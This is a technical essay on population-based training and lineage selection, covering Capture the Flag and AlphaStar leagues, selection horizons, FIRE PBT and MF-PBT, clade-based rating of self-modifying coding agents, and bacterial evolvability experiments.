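For each training game, the program draws one agent at random and then draws three others, favoring agents of similar skill. If P is the first agent's estimated chance of beating a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw is proportional to exp(−18 · (P − 0.5)²). The weight is 1 for an evenly matched candidate, 0.49 for one the first agent would beat 70% of the time, and 0.06 for one it would beat 90% of the time. The program then splits the four players into teams at random, so any two agents are sometimes partners and sometimes opponents.

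The results feed into Elo ratings. Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, which lets them estimate how two copies of agent i would do against two copies of agent j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2 · (R(i) − R(j)) / 400))

If each team consists of two copies of one agent, a lead of 100 rating points gives a 76% chance of winning. Training never includes such a game, because the four players are always different members of the population. Fitness is therefore extrapolated from games between mixed teams, and an agent raises its rating by helping whichever partner it gets.

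From time to time, the outer loop compares an agent with another drawn at random. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's weights, internal rewards and hyperparameters. The paper gives the condition as an estimated win probability below 70%, which taken literally would make some agents copy weaker ones. The intended condition is probably that the stronger agent has at least a 70% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 74 points. Each inherited setting then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent plays at least 1,000 games before its settings can change again. An agent played about 450,000 games in total, so its settings could change at most about 450 times.

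Early in training, agents had a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the internal reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents score both doubled. Defending the home base became more common at about the same time as that penalty grew. Following a teammate around became more common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. A later account, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), attributes these changes to reinforcement learning and evolution together, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

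The finished agents beat strong human players. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, practised for twelve hours against a fixed pair of agents and won only 25% of games on random maps. On a single unchanging map, however, they learned the agents' usual routes within six hours and could consistently win by avoiding them. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second, similar to human reaction times, and strong players won 21% of games against these agents.

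### How much did evolution contribute?

No published comparison removes only evolution. The closest uses a series of agents, each one step different from the last. Jaderberg and colleagues tested them on a version of the game without opponents, in which two copies of an agent fetch as many flags as they can.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard Quake points as rewards | 9 |
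| Population with PBT, standard Quake points as rewards | 14 |
| Population with PBT, evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| The same, plus the two-speed network | 37 |

Moving from self-play to a population adds varied partners and opponents as well as copying and mutation, so the rise from 9 to 14 could come from any of these. The game's scripted bots also reached 14. The step from 14 to 23 is more informative because both agents have a population and use PBT, and they differ only in whether the rewards evolve. This is decent evidence that letting the outer loop set the rewards helped, at least for fetching flags. The last step, from 23 to 37, comes from a better network.

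A run with 30 agents and the same matchmaking but no copying would have shown what selection among lineages adds. Without that run, the experiment shows that the system selected among lineages, but not how large the effect was.

### Selection and mutation as equations

PBT began as a recipe, and for years it had little theory behind it. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, model it as two processes running at different speeds. An agent has weights θ and hyperparameters h. The fast process is noisy gradient descent on a training loss L:

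dθ = −∇L(θ, h) dt + √(2/β) dB

The first term moves the weights downhill. The term dB is random noise that represents the effect of training on small batches of data, and a larger β means less noise.

The slow process is selection and mutation. Now and then an agent discards its weights and settings and copies agent j with probability

exp(F(j)) / Σ exp(F(k)), where the sum runs over all agents k.

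In the basic model, an agent's chance of being copied is proportional to the exponential of its fitness. The new agent keeps the copied agent's weights and adds a small random change to its hyperparameters. Every agent is equally likely to be overwritten, regardless of its fitness. For example, if three agents have fitness 0, 1 and 2, their exponentials are about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so they supply 9%, 24% and 67% of the copies.

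Unlike the top-20% rule, this rule depends on the scale of the scores. Applied directly to the ten agents in the earlier example, it would copy C about 55 times as often as G, because their scores differ by 4 and e⁴ is about 55. Borghi and colleagues therefore multiply the fitness by a constant, α, called the selection pressure. With α = 3, the best of the three agents just described would supply 95% of the copies.

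The model describes the distribution of the networks, since tracking thousands of them individually as they interact is impractical. Borghi and colleagues prove that as the population grows and the time between updates shrinks, random fluctuations average out and the distribution follows a deterministic equation.

The next step assumes that training is much faster than selection. Between one copy and the next, the weights then have time to settle into an equilibrium that depends only on the hyperparameters. Under the simplest kind of noise, the probability of finding weights θ is proportional to exp(−β · L(θ, h)), so networks with a low loss are the most common. Writing μ(θ | h) for this equilibrium, the weights drop out of the problem and each setting h has an "effective fitness":

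F̄(h) = log ∫ exp(F(θ, h)) · μ(θ | h) dθ

This averages over all the networks that training with h might produce, and the exponential gives the best ones more weight. Suppose one setting always yields a network with fitness 1, while another yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average fitness of 1, but the first has an effective fitness of 1 and the second about 1.43. Selection favours the erratic setting because its successes gain more copies than its failures lose.

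If selection is weak and mutations are small, the share ρ(h) of agents with setting h changes as follows:

∂ρ/∂t = ρ(h) · (F̄(h) − average F̄) + (σ²/2) · Δρ

The first term represents selection, which makes settings fitter than the population's average more common, at a rate equal to their advantage, and makes the rest rarer. The second term represents mutation, which spreads agents over neighbouring settings as heat spreads through metal, and σ is the typical size of a mutation. Mathematical biologists have long used equations of this form to model evolving populations.

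Borghi and colleagues prove that, under the exponential copying rule, the population's average setting approaches the one with the highest effective fitness. If the selection pressure is high enough, the squared distance between the two shrinks exponentially to within any chosen tolerance. The proof also assumes that there is a single best setting, that the initial population's spread includes it, and that effective fitness falls off steadily enough on either side of it.

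### What the equations leave out

Some gaps are technical. The proof for large populations requires a smooth, bounded fitness function and noise of equal strength in every direction. The original top-20% rule fits the framework, but Borghi and colleagues leave a rigorous proof for it to later work. They tested that rule on 500 networks learning to balance a pole on a cart. After 30 rounds, the successful settings had gathered in a small region, much as the theory would suggest.

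The separation of time scales is a bigger limitation for understanding what lineages pass on. If training always carries the weights to the same equilibrium, it makes no lasting difference whose weights an agent copied. H would take C's shortcut for a while, but by the next round it would play like any other network with H's settings. Only inherited hyperparameters would have a lasting effect. Inherited progress does fade this way in the model's own simulations. In a simple test with 100 agents and a deliberately biased training loss, the median fitness jumped at every copy step, then sank as training pulled the weights towards the wrong target.

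Real networks often don't forget so completely. When Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent identical, fixed hyperparameters, copying still changed the final results, for better or worse depending on the task. In the limit of fast training, it would have had no lasting effect, because every agent would have had the same effective fitness. The averaged equations therefore describe reasonably well how PBT tunes hyperparameters, but they poorly describe how it spreads learned behaviour.

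They also assume that an agent's fitness depends only on its own weights and settings. This is true for Atari, where the other networks in the population don't affect the score, but not for Capture the Flag, where each agent's rating comes from games with the other 29 agents. It would also be false in any league that copied agents according to their win rates.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy depends on what the rest of the population plays. Suppose that 60% plays rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Paper then averages 0.4 points, rock 0 and scissors −0.4. If every agent copies another by the exponential rule, the population becomes about 58% rock, 29% paper and 13% scissors. Paper keeps spreading until it is common enough for scissors to do best, and then scissors starts to spread. The average therefore has no fixed optimum to approach, and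 the convergence theorem does not apply.

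## Does AlphaStar select among lineages?

The October 2019 league does not select among lineages, because none of its published rules copies one learner's weights over another's. The league DeepMind announced in January 2019 started new agents from copies of existing ones. It probably favoured strong parents, but DeepMind did not explain how they were chosen. Both systems are called AlphaStar, and outside accounts of AlphaStar as an evolutionary system appeared months before the October paper.

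### The January league

The January league trained Protoss agents on a single map for 14 days. Its agents beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind described the training only briefly. The first agents imitated human games, as in the later league. Each new competitor then branched from an existing one, starting with a copy of its trained weights. The original stopped learning and stayed in the league as an opponent.

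A new competitor inherited its parent's skills but could also get a different learning objective, much as an agent in population-based training (PBT) copies weights and then alters the hyperparameters. Each agent had its own objective, which determined whom it had to beat and sometimes added a reward for a certain style of play. For example, one agent might have to beat a single rival, while another had to beat many opponents and build more of a particular unit. These objectives and the matchmaking odds changed during training.

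Whether this counts as selection depends on whether some competitors got more successors than others, and DeepMind's description fits either case. If three competitors, A, B and C, each get one successor, three lines remain, and branching only means saving a snapshot and continuing to train. If A gets two successors, B one and C none, C's line ends and A's traits become more common.

A patent application, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Matchmaking Policies* (Silver, Vinyals and Jaderberg, 2020), makes the second case more likely. It describes a pool of learners and fixed policies. Once a learner has trained for long enough or reached a set level of performance, the system saves a fixed copy of it. The learner may then copy the weights of another policy in the pool, with altered hyperparameters and a new rule for choosing opponents. The inventors expect this to steadily improve the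 performance of the whole pool, which makes most sense if learners tend to move to better weights.

However, the application gives no rule for choosing the parent, and it describes the step as optional. It doesn't name either league. Its earliest provisional filing dates from 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced the first league, but the final text also includes techniques from the October paper. The wording is also broad enough to cover the October resets, since one of the fixed policies in the pool can be the supervised network.

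Outside readers assumed that the January league used ordinary PBT. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective*, call it Lamarckian evolution, in which the winner's weights overwrite the loser's. But they take the overwriting step from earlier work on PBT, and DeepMind's announcement does not mention it. Irpan also describes the system as PBT in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (February 2019), but warns that most of the details were still vague. Neither account is independent evidence that the league overwrote losing agents' weights with those of winners.

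The league's history doesn't settle whether AlphaStar selects among lineages. DeepMind reported that risky early attacks were popular at first and later gave way to strategies such as building a stronger economy. Selection would produce this pattern if the lineages that relied on early attacks died out, but so would ordinary learning if each agent gave up those attacks once its opponents could stop them.

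### Drawing the final agents from a Nash distribution

DeepMind chose the January league's final agents by sampling from its Nash distribution, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit. This distribution is defined for a game in which each side chooses a player from the league and the two chosen players then play StarCraft. It gives each player a probability of being chosen, set so that an opponent who knows the probabilities can gain as little as possible. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, and D loses to all three, then A, B and C each get a probability of one third and D gets zero.

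The Nash distribution can favor a different player than average win rate does. Suppose a league has two strong players, A and B, and eight weak ones. A beats B in 60% of games and each weak player in 80%, while B beats every weak player every time. B has the higher average, at 93% against A's 78%. But the Nash distribution puts all its weight on A, because A beats every other player more than half the time.

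DeepMind sampled agents without replacement, so, as Irpan notes, a different agent played each game of a match. A human opponent therefore couldn't learn one agent's habits over the five games.

In October, Vinyals and colleagues used the Nash distribution only for analysis. They calculated it over the league's players at each point in training and found most of the weight on recent ones, which suggests that the league was not cycling through the same strategies. The agents they tested against humans were the three main agents.

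### What the October rules do to each line

Apart from the resets, Vinyals and colleagues describe no step that replaces a learner's weights with another network's. They mention PBT only as related work, when discussing the Capture the Flag agents. Weights routinely move between machines only when the computers playing a learner's games fetch its latest version, which they do every ten seconds.

DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player* is an open-source reconstruction of the league, not DeepMind's own code, but it matches the paper's text on resets. Each type of agent has a "mutate" function that handles them. This function can restore an exploiter's supervised weights but cannot load a rival's, and it does nothing for a main agent.

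DeepMind also reported that, unlike in its earlier work, training in the October league was fully automated and began only with supervised agents, not with agents from past experiments. Some earlier runs had therefore probably inherited weights from agents that researchers chose to keep, which was no longer possible in the October league.

All four learners of a race belong to one family because they start from the same supervised network. Each branch of that family, called a line here, has a beginning and an end. The table shows estimates of how long each kind of line lasts, assuming that learners process 50,000 steps a second and exploiters always run to their time limit.

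| Learner | When its line ends | Estimated length | Estimated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Only when the run ends | 44 days, about 95 snapshots | 120 million |
| Main exploiter | At every snapshot | 22 hours | 2.5 million |
| League exploiter | After a snapshot, with a 25% chance | 44 hours on average, or four snapshots | 5 million |

The league began with three main agents and had to end with the same three lineages, because no match result could remove a main agent or copy it into a second learner. A main agent that lost often would get different opponents and different gradient updates, but it would continue training. Its snapshots branch off from the lineage and never train again.

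A main exploiter's line ends at its snapshot, whether it has succeeded or run out of time, and success ends it sooner. An exploiter that beats all three main agents in over 70% of games after 10⁹ steps loses its weights after about six hours, while one that never does keeps them for 22 hours. This difference in lifespan does not usefully select for failure, because the next exploiter starts from the same supervised weights either way and inherits nothing from the longer-lived line.

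Chance determines how long a league exploiter's line lasts, because the 25% risk of a reset at each snapshot does not depend on how well the exploiter plays. A line lasts 1/0.25 = 4 snapshots on average, but a quarter of lines end at their first snapshot and almost a third survive the first four. Over the whole run, the six league exploiters would go through roughly 140 resets, and the longest line would probably reach about 20 snapshots, or nine days. Beating the whole league early would only make the exploiter face its next possible reset sooner.

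### Checking the time scales

AlphaStar waits 370 milliseconds on average between observations, so a ten-minute game takes about 1,600 steps. By this estimate, a main agent trains on about 1.2 million games in the 11 hours between its snapshots. In 44 days, a learner would process 1.9×10¹¹ steps, enough for 95 such intervals.

The number of games could be half as large, because the system trains on the data from each game twice and the figure of 50,000 steps a second probably counts both passes. Even then, a main agent would have learned from about 60 million games. By comparison, the most experienced agent in the January league had played for the equivalent of 200 years, which Vinyals and Silver put at about 10 million games in a Reddit Q&A.

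The size of the league is one check on the hours. At 50,000 steps a second, the main agents would add 285 players, the league exploiters at least 570 and the main exploiters at least 140, for a total of about 1,000. The actual total was almost 900, so the learners probably ran a little slower than that on average.

A second check uses the player that Vinyals and colleagues call player 40, which joined the league on day 20. A league that added about 20 players a day would have had 40 by day 2, so the number probably counts the snapshots of a single main agent. Forty snapshots in 20 days is one every 12 hours, close to the estimated 11 hours. Using 12 hours instead of 11 lowers the expected size of the league to about 920 players.

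*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021) gives a different schedule. It describes a scaled-down version, built from the paper and DeepMind's released pseudocode, in which every learner saves a snapshot when its win rate reaches 70% or after about 4×10⁹ steps. If the full league had worked this way, a main agent could have gone 22 hours between snapshots and saved as few as 48. The total of almost 900 players doesn't rule this out, because early snapshots could make up the difference, but player 40 fits the 12-hour schedule better. The choice of schedule affects how often main agents saved copies, not whether their lines could end.

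### Four things called selection

Part of the confusion about AlphaStar comes from the word "selection", which can refer to at least four different events in these systems.

| Event | October league | January league | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one learner's weights into another | No | Yes, but the rule is unknown | Yes, from stronger to weaker agents |
| Ending a learner's line | Exploiters only, on a schedule or by chance | Possibly | Yes, when a stronger agent's copy replaces it |
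| Choosing a frozen player more often as an opponent | Yes | Yes | No frozen players |
| Choosing which agents to use after training | The main agents, by design | A sample from the Nash distribution | Yes |

Selection among lineages requires that learners be copied, and that some get more copies than others because of how they behave. Copying alone passes on traits directly, whether or not they are useful. The Capture the Flag agents clearly meet both conditions, and the October league meets neither. The January league meets the first and probably the second, so it is safe to describe it as having "branching lineages", but "survival of the fittest" goes beyond what DeepMind published.

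Ending lineages can change a population even without copying, if learners with certain traits survive longer than others. For example, if a league reset its two worst exploiters every day, the exploiters that continued training would be those whose habits had kept them out of the bottom two, and those habits would persist in the population. The October league has no rule that resets the worst performers.

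Prioritised fictitious self-play gives extra games to frozen players that a learner finds hard to beat. These games train the learner to beat whatever the frozen player does, which is almost the reverse of selecting for that behaviour. The frozen player's weights never change and no learner inherits them, so the extra games don't reward its success. An effective early attack can therefore lead the main agents to learn a good defence without any of them learning to carry out the attack.

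Choosing which agents to use after training passes on their traits only if more training starts from them. If researchers had started their next league from the January agents that had beaten professionals, those agents' habits would have spread to new learners, and the researchers would have been acting as a slow outer loop of selection. In the October project, the choice was narrow because the main agents were the intended product from the start. Vinyals and colleagues tested them against humans at three fixed points: before league training, after 27 days and after 44 days. Every Grandmaster-level agent was therefore the latest version in a lineage that had never had to compete with another lineage for its place.

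## How far ahead does selection over lineages look?

When an outer loop copies strong agents over weak ones, an action can affect how far an agent's weights spread long after the episode ends. The selection horizon is the longest delay after which an action's consequences can still change whether the outer loop copies or ends the lineage that took it. In PBT this horizon is longer than an episode and in principle extends to the end of the run, but late consequences usually count for much less than early ones. How much less depends on the interval between copy decisions, the fitness measure, population size, and heritability, meaning how reliably a trait persists through copying and further training.

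### Episode, interval and run

The Capture the Flag agents show how different the relevant spans of time are.

| Span | What happens at its end | Length in Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | The return stops counting rewards | 5 minutes of play |
| Interval | The outer loop may overwrite the agent | At least 1,000 games, or 83 hours of play |
| Run | Training stops | About 450,000 games, or over four years of play |

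Gradient updates don't account for anything that happens after the five minutes. A consequence that arrives within the interval can affect the next copy decision directly, but a later one can matter only if the lineage survives every copy decision in between.

The fitness measure determines which parts of the interval count. Jaderberg and colleagues scored their reinforcement-learning agents on only the last ten episodes of each interval. If a habit lowers an agent's scores early in the interval but raises them by the end, the outer loop selects for the gain and ignores the early losses. Those losses would count if fitness were the total reward over the interval. Ten episodes are also a small sample, so luck strongly influences which agents get copied.

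### Growth factors multiply

A run contains many copy decisions, and their effects compound. Call an agent with some trait a carrier. Let w(k) be the average number of carriers that one carrier leaves after round k, including itself if it survives. While the trait is rare, the expected number of carriers after K rounds is

E[N(K)] = N(0) · w(1) · w(2) · … · w(K)

Under PBT's top-20% rule, an agent in the bottom fifth leaves no carriers, an agent in the middle leaves one, and an agent in the top fifth leaves two on average (itself and one copy). A carrier with a 20% chance of landing in the bottom fifth and no chance of reaching the top fifth therefore has a growth factor of 0.8.

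Suppose a trait has growth factors of 0.8, 0.8 and 2.0 in three successive rounds. The product is 1.28, so the expected number of carriers rises by 28% over the three rounds, even though it falls in the first two. The outer loop uses only current scores, but over the run it can still favour a trait whose benefit arrives in the third round.

That average doesn't show how often the trait is lost early. A single carrier survives the first two rounds with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so in 36% of cases the trait disappears before its benefit arrives.

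An early benefit and a late one can give a trait very different chances of survival, even when the expected number of descendants is the same. The order of the factors doesn't change their product, but if the doubling came first, two carriers would face the two bad rounds. If their fates were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.36², or 13%.

Population geneticists have found the same asymmetry. Ripa and Dieckmann (2013) cite Peischl and Kirkpatrick's result that, when a new mutation's advantage varies over time, its chance of establishing itself depends on its average advantage, with extra weight on the times when few individuals carry it. A calculation in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* similarly shows that, among mutations that help in one environment and hurt in another, most of those that take over arise near the start of a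 favourable period.

The top-20% rule adds two limits. If a trait always puts its carriers in the bottom fifth for one round, its growth factor in that round is 0, and no later benefit can make up for it. The factor also cannot rise much above 2, however large the late benefit is. One doubling makes up for three rounds at 0.8 (the product is 1.02) but not for four (0.82).

A trait with a delayed benefit therefore needs luck to survive the early rounds, unless the population is large or the trait's early disadvantage is small. In a large population, the trait may arise in several agents. With five carriers instead of one, the chance of losing them all in the first two rounds falls from 36% to 0.6%, if their fates are independent. If the early disadvantage is small enough that the risk of loss is only 5% per round, a single carrier survives both rounds 90% of the time.

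The trait also has to persist while the agents keep learning. If gradient updates erase it in 10% of carriers during each interval, the expected number after three rounds is 1.28 × 0.9³ = 0.93, and selection no longer favours it. This is a serious obstacle for any trait that lowers reward within an episode, because the inner loop continually trains against it.

How often early and late success differ has to be measured. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, short-term fitness predicted most, but not all, of the long-term outcome.

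### Why short horizons favour small learning rates

The best-studied conflict between early and late success in neural networks comes from the learning rate. Lowering it usually improves a network's score almost immediately but slows later learning.

A network with just two weights is enough to show why. Suppose the loss (the error that training reduces) rises steeply as the first weight moves away from its best value, and the gradients for this weight are noisy. With a high learning rate, the weight keeps jumping around its best value. The loss rises only gently with the second weight, which starts far from its best value and needs many large steps to get there. The table follows two learners from the same starting point, one with a learning rate of 0.5 and the other with 0.05. (The curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the noise has a variance of 1 and affects only the first weight, and the second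 weight starts 10 units away.)

| Steps | Loss at rate 0.5 | Loss at rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

An outer loop that compared the learners after 10 steps would copy the one with the low learning rate, but an outer loop that compared them after 200 steps would copy the one with the high rate. If the high-rate learner then lowered its rate to 0.05 for another 50 steps, its loss would fall to 0.08, compared with 0.40 for the learner that had used the low rate from the start.

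Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed this effect in a similar problem with 1,000 dimensions. They compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). A greedy schedule, which always minimised the loss one step ahead, had an expected loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. The best fixed settings reached 42.19. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25 by keeping the learning rate high for about 50 steps and then lowering it.

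The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually present when training a neural network. Without noise, a lower learning rate has no jitter to remove, and Wu and colleagues found that the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. They also proved that the greedy learning rate is optimal for a noisy one-dimensional problem without momentum, where there is no slow direction to neglect.

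They found the same bias in a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits. They looked for the best learning-rate schedule over horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, then trained the network with each schedule for 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen for 100 steps lowered the rate far too fast, and the network's final training loss was more than a thousand times what it was with the schedule chosen for 20,000. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

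These experiments used gradient descent to adjust the learning rate, without a population. They show that a short horizon is enough to cause the problem even when the search for the best settings works well.

### Predicting which networks will improve

PBT has the same weakness, and its inventors called it "inherently greedy" from the start. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured how much this hurts performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. They used PBT to adjust the learning rate of 50 networks, comparing the networks every 2,400 training steps. PBT lowered the rate almost immediately. New networks trained from scratch with PBT's schedules classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for networks trained with a hand-tuned schedule.

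The hand-tuned schedule first lowers its main learning rate after 30 passes through the training data, which is about 15 of PBT's intervals. A network that kept a high rate that long would have to survive 15 copy decisions while its rivals made quick gains by lowering theirs. At a 20% risk of replacement each time, its chance of surviving all 15 would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

Dalibard and Jaderberg's solution, FIRE PBT, uses a network's rate of improvement to predict its long-term performance. It divides the population into groups, each of which runs ordinary PBT with its own fitness measure. The bottom group greedily selects for the current score. Every other group selects for weights that would improve quickly if they trained with the hyperparameters of the group below.

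Separate networks called evaluators measure how fast a network's weights can improve. An evaluator copies the weights of a network in one of the upper groups, takes the hyperparameters of the best network in the group below, and trains while the system records its scores. The system then compares evaluators' learning curves from points where their scores are similar. The faster an evaluator improves from there, the higher the fitness of the network whose weights it copied. If an evaluator is improving significantly faster than the lower group's best network, that network copies the evaluator's weights. A successful lineage can therefore train at a high learning rate in an upper group before moving down to a group with a lower rate.

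FIRE PBT assumes that when two networks have similar scores and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. On ImageNet, its schedules reached 76.5% accuracy with 50 networks, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule, and 76.0% with only 22. On two simulated walking tasks, it learned faster and reached higher scores than PBT and random search, though with only three runs per method.

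### Selecting at several speeds

Doulazmi and colleagues lengthen the selection interval itself, arguing that the best way to judge long-term performance is to measure it directly. Their method, MF-PBT, splits 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. The groups that select often adapt quickly, while a change to an agent in the slowest group has 50 million steps to improve its performance before the next selection.

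Agents can also move between groups. After its ordinary PBT round, a group compares the agents in the third quarter of its ranking with the best agents from other groups. If the outside agent is better, the weaker agent copies its weights. It also copies the outside agent's hyperparameters if that agent comes from a slower group, but otherwise takes them from the best agent in its own group. This prevents a learning rate that a fast group has lowered too early from spreading to slower groups.

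The researchers tested MF-PBT on five tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move, with seven runs per task. They compared it with random search and a version of PBT that selected every million steps, each with the same number of agents.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
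| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The problem is clearest on Walker2D. After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search, which trains a population without selection. Over the next 950 million steps, PBT gained only 48 more points, while random search more than doubled its score. By the end, selection had left PBT's best agent behind random search's on every task except Hopper, where the two were nearly equal.

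A longer interval helped even without separate groups. When all 32 agents used the same selection interval, the best was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, and most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search. No single interval was best on every task, because a long one lets weak agents train for longer before the outer loop replaces them. MF-PBT did about as well as the best single interval or better, and usually learned faster.

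In a run of 3 billion steps, the lineage of the best Humanoid agent passed through both fast and slower groups. The learning rate rose briefly in the fast groups, fell gradually in the slower groups, and then dropped sharply in the fast groups to fine-tune the result. By contrast, in one ordinary PBT run on the same task, the learning rate collapsed and the score stopped improving after 340 million steps.

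Short-sighted selection also affects what agents learn to do. On Humanoid, agents can get stuck running on one leg, because any change to this gait at first makes the score much worse. An agent learning a better gait would probably be overwritten before it succeeded. In tests with fixed hyperparameters, where ordinary PBT sometimes did worse than independent agents, MF-PBT improved the results significantly.

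### Choosing parents by their descendants

An outer loop can also take descendants into account directly. Several recent systems do something like PBT with coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. An agent edits its own program to produce a child, but the language model inside it stays the same. The children can then edit themselves, which produces a growing family tree.

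One such system, *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), treats an agent's coding score as a sign of how well it can improve itself, since editing its own program is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a high-scoring agent may still have disappointing descendants, while a mediocre one may found a successful line. They therefore rate an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. Their ideal measure is "clade-metaproductivity" (CMP):

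CMP(a) = the expected score of the best agent in a's clade when the search ends

This measure doesn't depend on when an improvement arrives, as long as it arrives before the end. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing its exact value would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will be beneficial in the long run. They assume that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are equally reliable whenever they are run, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that every self-modification uses the same amount.

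Nobody knows the true CMP during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade

Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 12 of 30, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 24 of 40. A has the better score of its own, but its clade (the agent and its descendants together) has passed 45% of its tests and B's has passed 56%, so B is more likely to produce the next child. The choice is partly random, which gives agents with few test results a chance. Until a new agent has descendants, HGM can score it only on its own results.

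HGM also keeps every agent in its tree, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine, so a bad early score makes an agent less likely to become a parent soon but doesn't delete it. In PBT, a growth factor of 0 ends a lineage permanently.

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues measured how well different ratings correlated with the score of an agent's best descendant. They left the branch containing this descendant out of HGM's rating, since including it would have made the test circular. They used 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and a second benchmark, Polyglot. They also tested the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which rates agents by their own performance too.

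| System | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot | Final score on SWE-bench | Final score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, HGM's lead on SWE-bench shrinks, with correlations of 0.51 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its lead on Polyglot grows. An agent's own score is therefore somewhat informative about its descendants, though less so than its clade's record.

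The evidence that this produces better agents is weaker. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the SWE-bench problems and 20.3% of the Polyglot problems. On SWE-bench, HGM solved two more problems out of 60 than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also used less than half the computing time there, but much of this saving probably came from another change that lets it test old agents and create new ones at the same time. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of that change from the benefit of rating agents by their clades.

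### Bacteria that evolved to evolve

HGM counts descendants by design, but a three-year experiment with bacteria shows that simply replacing failed lineages can also favour traits that help in later rounds. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch repeatedly between two forms, one that makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of its liquid and one that makes no cellulose. Each form creates conditions that favour mutants of the other form.

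Each of the four populations had eight lineages, and each lineage began every round as a single colony of one form. After three or six days, depending on the direction of the switch, the researchers looked for a colony of the other form and used it to start the next round. If they found none, the lineage was extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it. Without these replacements, all four populations would have died out early.

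In each of three populations, the descendants of a single lineage came to dominate, and the fourth population died out after failing to make its 48th switch. In two of the three, the winning lineages had damaged DNA-repair genes, which raised their mutation rate more than 300-fold across the whole genome. In the third, mutations became concentrated in one regulatory gene over 80 switches, as a sequence of seven DNA letters there began to repeat. Cells often gain or lose a repeat when they copy their DNA, which turns the gene off or on and switches the cell to the other form. The mutation rate at this spot eventually rose about 10,000-fold, while the rate elsewhere stayed normal. Once lineages were switching in this way, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per round.

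If 26% of lineages fail each round and survivors fill the empty places, a lineage that never fails grows by a factor of about 1.35 (1/0.74) per round while it is rare, and this advantage compounds.

A follow-up experiment by Barnett and colleagues shows that selection over lineages can favor a mutation for its effect on the next switch. They started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra repeat and gave them only 24 hours to make each switch. Most made the first switch by losing the extra repeat, and all of these failed at the second. Others made the first switch by gaining three more repeats, which made their next mutation much more likely, and their descendants survived to the end. After ten rounds, the surviving lineages had an average of eight extra repeats.

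The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reasonably treats the main experiment as proof that the ability to evolve can evolve through selection. However, the experiment did not require cells to sacrifice immediate growth, because each mutation that caused a switch produced the form that grew best at the time. The same two challenges also kept recurring, so a mechanism that had helped before would help again. Selection among lineages had to favor some ways of succeeding immediately over others, which is much easier than preserving a trait whose growth factor stays below 1 for several rounds.

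## Does the outer loop reward sacrifices that pay off in later episodes?

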